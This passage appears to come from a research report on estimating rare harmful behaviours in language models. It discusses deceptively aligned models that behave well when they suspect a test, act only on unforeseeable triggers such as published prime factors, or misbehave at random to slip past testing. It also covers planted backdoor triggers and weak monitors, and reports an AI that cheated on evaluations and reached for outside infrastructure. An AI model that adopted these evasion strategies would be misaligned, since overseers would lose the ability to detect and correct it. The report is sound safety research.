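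A larger change between testing and deployment made the forecast less accurate in the password game. When the test used only the mildest type of prompt and deployment used the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training with the same mismatch reduced this error about 59-fold, but required samples from the deployment distribution.

Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small public trial, although neither captures later changes in what people ask. OpenAI has developed a simulation that estimates how often behaviours occur on prompts resembling those in deployment. Eshra and colleagues note that this simulation loses resolution for very rare events, so their rates must still be extrapolated even when the prompts are realistic.

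The forecast also assumes that the n queries are independent draws, which isn't true when attackers learn from their failures. An attacker who keeps the most promising attempt and modifies it can reach, in a few hundred steps, a query that random draws from D would almost never produce. The relevant n is then much larger than the number of queries the attacker sends, and the tester has no obvious way to calculate it. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse experiments to attackers who don't adapt.

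They also propose continuing the forecasts after release. The developer would track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and estimate how many more queries the model could answer before the risk became too high. Recent queries would keep the sample up to date and add points further out in the tail. The forecast would still miss a new kind of attack until the first examples arrived, and if the first example had an elicitation probability of 50%, it would have an even chance of producing a harmful answer.

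## How far can an estimate be trusted when the true probability is unknown?

Nobody can check an estimate of 10⁻¹², or a forecast for a billion queries, by counting how often the output occurs. A tester can still test the method on more common outputs, compare it with other methods or rerun it, but each check catches only some errors. Even a correct calculation can mislead if the judge mislabels outputs or if real users send different prompts from those used in the estimate.

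### Checking the method on more common events

The most direct check is to run the method on behaviours that ordinary sampling can measure. Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP this way, and Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request. The reference values become imprecise near the lowest probabilities that sampling can measure. Ten hits in 10,000 samples give an estimate of 10⁻³, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. With one hit, the interval runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, so two estimates that differ a hundredfold could both fall within it.

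Good results on common events may not carry over to rare ones. QLD, for example, became much less accurate as its target tokens got rarer.

A tester can look for such a trend by holding back the rarest events that sampling can still measure. If a large run gives decent reference values down to 10⁻⁶, the tester can settle every detail of the method on behaviours above 10⁻⁵, then predict the rates of those between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ before looking at their reference values. Jones and colleagues did something similar when they used a much smaller test to forecast the worst of up to 90,000 held-out queries. So did Parulekar and Liu when they tuned GA-AMLS on fairly common tokens and tested it on rarer ones.

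This check can detect an error that grows steadily as events get rarer, but not a second cause of failure that matters only at probabilities too low to measure by sampling.

### Comparing methods and repeating runs

Agreement between two methods is better evidence if they tend to fail in different ways. MHIS often misses triggering prompts, which makes its estimates too low, while QLD's are usually too high. Agreement between these two would be more reassuring than agreement between QLD and GA-AMLS, which both start from the activations of ordinary prompts and assume independence. But if ordinary prompts never contain a certain trigger phrase and MHIS never finds it, all three estimates will be too low. Disagreement is more informative because it proves at least one method is wrong.

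Rerunning a method reveals less, because it measures only random variation from sampling and doesn't test the method's assumptions. When Parulekar and Liu reran QLD and GA-AMLS, the estimates for each token barely changed, even where they were far from the true probability.

A modest number of runs may not show how much an estimate varies from run to run. Yang and colleagues explain this using the squared relative error, (p̂/p − 1)². An estimate that is too low adds at most 1 to the sum of these errors, while one that is 10 times too high adds 81 and one that is 100 times too high adds 9,801. If an extreme overestimate happens once in 10,000 runs, a set of 100 runs will miss it 99% of the time. The runs will then look consistent, though most of their estimates may be too low.

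Yang and colleagues therefore judge a method by the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of its estimates stay within. This measure is more stable, but it requires the true probability and takes a lot of computation for many events. Their single-word tests alone took about 25 million forward passes on batches of 128 sequences, which limited them to small models and short answers.

### Planting a failure at a known rate

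A tester can also create a rare failure and see whether the method detects it. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) planted dangerous inputs at a chosen rate. In their grid-navigation task, a test contained 0.15 trap-filled layouts on average, so around 86% of tests would contain none, while a deployment contained about three on average. In an example from a simple version of their password game, the forecast for the worst prompt was equivalent to a 35% chance of revealing the password, but the actual chance was 93%.

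A stricter test would be to train the failure into the model. For example, every prompt from D could include a random nine-digit code, and the tester could train the model to misbehave when it sees one particular code. The tester can confirm the behaviour by using that code, so p is at least 10⁻⁹. A colleague who doesn't know the code can then try to estimate p.

However, planting a trigger sets only a minimum for the true probability, because the model might also misbehave on prompts without the code. Even 10 million such prompts with no misbehavior would only bound that extra probability at 3 × 10⁻⁷. The test can therefore show that an estimate is far too low, but not that an estimate of 10⁻⁸ is too high. A planted trigger may also be easier or harder to detect than a natural failure.

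Yang and colleagues avoid planting by using word events with known probabilities, but these aren't real safety failures. They say that constructing events that are realistic, rare and verifiable is a research topic in its own right.

### Estimates and certified bounds

None of these checks turns an estimate into a certified bound, which is a limit that is wrong with at most a stated probability under stated assumptions. The rule of three does give a certified upper bound if the draws from D are independent and the judge is correct.

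Importance sampling also gives a certified bound, but in the less useful direction. Its estimate is never negative and its average is p. By Markov's inequality, a quantity with these properties exceeds 20 times its average at most 5% of the time:

Pr[p̂ ≥ 20p] ≤ 1/20.

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is more than p̂/20. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ gives a lower bound of 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

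No similar argument gives an upper bound, since an unbiased method can return a thousandth of the true value in almost every run if its proposal rarely samples a region. An upper bound requires knowing something about the prompts in that region. GA-AMLS doesn't provide even the lower bound, because in theory it gives an unbiased estimate only of the probability under its fitted distribution of activations.

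### When the judge makes mistakes

All the methods estimate how often the judge flags an output, which may differ from how often the target behaviour occurs. If the judge flags a share r of the true cases and wrongly flags a share f of the other outputs, then

Pr[flag] = rp + f(1 − p).

With p = 10⁻⁷, r = 1 and f = 1 in 10,000, the probability of a flag is about 10⁻⁴. The estimate is 1,000 times too high, and 99.9% of the flags are false. Better sampling would not correct this error, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the probability of a flag, not of the rare output.

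To get p to within 10% by measuring f and subtracting it, the tester would need to know f to within 10⁻⁸, which would take about a trillion correctly labelled outputs. Having a second, more careful judge examine only the flagged outputs takes much less work. If that judge wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 of the false alarms, the final estimate is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, only twice the true value. This works only if the two judges don't make the same mistakes. With importance sampling, the review should begin with the flagged outputs that have the largest weights, since one mislabelled output can account for most of the estimate.

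The false-alarm rate f also depends on the outputs being judged. If a judge never flags a plain refusal, its f can be very low on a prompt that the model nearly always refuses and much higher on prompts that lead to borderline answers.

If the judge misses failures, the estimate will be too low. Missing half of them at random only halves the estimate, which is a small error for probabilities this low. Missing a whole type of failure can be worse. If that type accounts for 99% of failures, the estimate will be 100 times too low, and the error can't be detected from the flagged outputs.

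When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counted models' attempts to cheat on its evaluations, it revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used manually identified examples to estimate how many attempts the monitor missed. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. This is reasonable if few false alarms remain, although the monitor may miss a larger share of the attempts that people also find hard to recognise.

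Even a consistent judge needs a cut-off, which is part of the definition of the behaviour, so changing it changes the probability being estimated. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues used a judge that gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, and counted scores of at least 0.75 as harmful. For sycophancy and hallucination, another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted only if both scores were at least 50. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that a judge doesn't detect.

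### Catastrophe detectors built from weaker models

That warning matters most when the judge has to recognise a catastrophe planned by a model more capable than itself. In the Alignment Research Center's 2024 post on tail risk, Mark Xu says that nobody yet knows how to build a suitable catastrophe detector. It would need a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe, and it would have to be possible for a useful model to operate while almost never triggering it.

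Xu's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine each action that the stronger model proposes. The weaker model would get several advantages:

- more time to think than the stronger model had
- the chance to question the stronger model about each part of the action and look for inconsistencies
- the ability to run its own experiments to check the answers and look for side effects
- permission to flag anything it doesn't understand

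The plan can still fail if the stronger model proposes a catastrophic action that the detector doesn't recognise. If the detector has a low but nonzero chance of recognising such actions, the estimate will be too low but may still be high enough to raise suspicion. If the detector has no chance of recognising them and the stronger model knows this, the stronger model can act catastrophically and still look benign.

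The detector might also flag certain harmless actions, much as image classifiers can mislabel pictures that someone has altered slightly. If a benign model produces such actions more often than a deceptive model makes a real mistake in testing, we can't use the estimates to tell the two models apart.

Even a weak detector could be useful in training. Xu gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. A skilled thief, or the system itself, might tamper with the sensors, and the detector might catch only one attempt in a trillion. Developers who could estimate the probability of detectable tampering might train the system to reduce it, and so reduce tampering in general. But the training might make tampering harder to detect instead of less common.

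Xu hopes to improve detectors by distinguishing actions that look benign because they are benign from actions that look benign because the model chose them to look that way. The center calls this approach mechanistic anomaly detection. The center gave detectors lower priority than estimation methods because Xu thought estimation was more likely to fail.

### When real prompts differ from test prompts

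A perfect judge and an exact calculation still give the probability only under D. Let U be the distribution of real users' prompts, and suppose that no prompt is more than k times as likely under U as under D. The probability in deployment is then

p_U = Σ U(x) C(M(x)) ≤ k Σ D(x) C(M(x)) = kp.

With p = 10⁻⁹ and k = 1,000, the probability in deployment is at most 10⁻⁶. At a billion queries a day, this allows up to 1,000 failures a day on average.

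The bound is useless against adversarial users. An attacker who knows one triggering prompt x can send it every time, so U(x) = 1 and k must be at least 1/D(x). But p is at least D(x), because x triggers the behaviour. The bound kp is therefore at least 1 and rules nothing out. If D(x) = 0, no value of k works.

Often the limit k holds for most prompts but not all. If a share s of real prompts falls outside it, the bound becomes

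p_U ≤ kp + s.

If even one prompt in a million is of a new kind, the bound can't be below 10⁻⁶, however small p is. Claiming that a failure happens less than once in a billion real queries therefore requires knowing almost everything about what users send.

RARETRAP's estimates change so much with the prompt distribution that one distribution is rarely enough. Eshra and colleagues argue that severe behaviour should be rare under every distribution that their procedure produces. A tester can cover several distributions at once by mixing them. If ten distributions are mixed equally, each prompt is at most ten times as likely under any one of them as under the mixture, so multiplying the mixture's estimate by ten gives an upper limit on the probability under each distribution.

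### Widening the distribution

Xu suggests two ways to make D more likely to contain realistic catastrophic inputs. The simpler one is to add random noise to the training inputs. With enough noise, D becomes uniform over all possible inputs and is certain to include any catastrophic ones. But most of the catastrophic inputs may be nonsense that no user would send, and the realistic ones may contribute almost nothing to p. Xu thinks lowering the probability of failure on random inputs might still make the model safer in practice.

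The other way is to use a red team, perhaps with AI systems that rewrite training inputs or invent new ones. Any such process turns random choices into prompts, so it defines a distribution over prompts. The tester can then estimate the small probability that the red team would find a catastrophic input, even if it never finds one.

Accidents can also produce situations that nobody planned to test. AISI describes a cybersecurity evaluation that a configuration mistake made impossible to solve. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing code and running it on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A distribution of only solvable tasks would not have included this situation.

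Neither of Xu's proposals covers an input that the model anticipates but the testers don't know about or can't create. A deceptively aligned model might plan to act when it meets such an input after its release, and no distribution the testers build will give that input a meaningful probability. Xu suggests that the input might be the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects someone to solve, or a future event that it predicts from obscure sociological principles.

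For example, the model could produce the output only when its input contains the prime factors of a published 2,048-bit number. It can check the factors by multiplying them, even if it couldn't find them itself. A random guess would have less than a 10⁻³⁰⁰ chance of being right. An estimate that small could be correct under D and still not measure the risk once somebody publishes the factors.

Xu hopes to predict the distribution of future inputs as well as the model can. If the model has information that a dangerous input is coming, the estimate should use it. This is closely related to eliciting latent knowledge, the unsolved problem of extracting the information a model holds internally.

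### Can a rough estimate expose a deceptive model?

Xu argues that even an inaccurate estimate could expose a deceptive model that occasionally mistakes a test for real use, because a benign model would almost never take a catastrophic action by accident.

The gap between the deceptive model's probability and the benign model's could be enormous. Suppose the deceptive model acts by mistake on one test input in a trillion, while the benign model would do so with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. Ordinary testing would find nothing for either model, but an estimator wrong by a factor of a million in either direction could still separate them. The estimator mainly has to detect that the model would deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions.

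Xu notes that a deceptive model could misbehave at random, without trying to recognise tests, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to do so eventually in deployment. If the probability were one in a billion per query, the model would have a 99.9% chance of passing a million tests, but would misbehave about once a day when deployed at a billion queries a day.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

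- The model must sometimes make its mistake on inputs that D can produce. A model that waits for the prime factors might never make one.
- The detector must catch some of these actions and raise even fewer false alarms. With f = 10⁻⁴, both models in the example would get an estimate of about 10⁻⁴.
- The estimator must detect the mechanism behind the deliberate choice. A method based on activations from ordinary prompts could miss a mechanism that those prompts never activate.
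- The benign model's probability must really be tiny. If D includes requests to cause harm, an obedient model without any hidden plan might sometimes comply.

The last assumption seems easier to satisfy than the others, since the tester can leave such requests out of D. The second is much harder to satisfy. To distinguish the two models in the example, the tester would need a false-alarm rate well below one in a trillion, and confirming that rate by sampling would take trillions of correctly labelled outputs.

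### Models that suspect a test

Models now often mention that they might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of being in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes test prompts a less reliable substitute for real ones, although it doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, or that it does the same in ordinary use.

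In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and only the remaining 4% of prompts show how it would otherwise behave. If a test of 65,536 prompts found no bad behaviour, only about 2,600 of those prompts would be informative. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of about 1.1 in 1,000 on the probability of bad behaviour when the model doesn't suspect a test, 25 times weaker than the bound from the full sample. This bound also assumes that the 2,600 prompts resemble real use.

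To make this correction, the tester needs to know which prompts made the model suspicious, usually by reading its written reasoning. But a model may not write down every suspicion. AISI also found that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.
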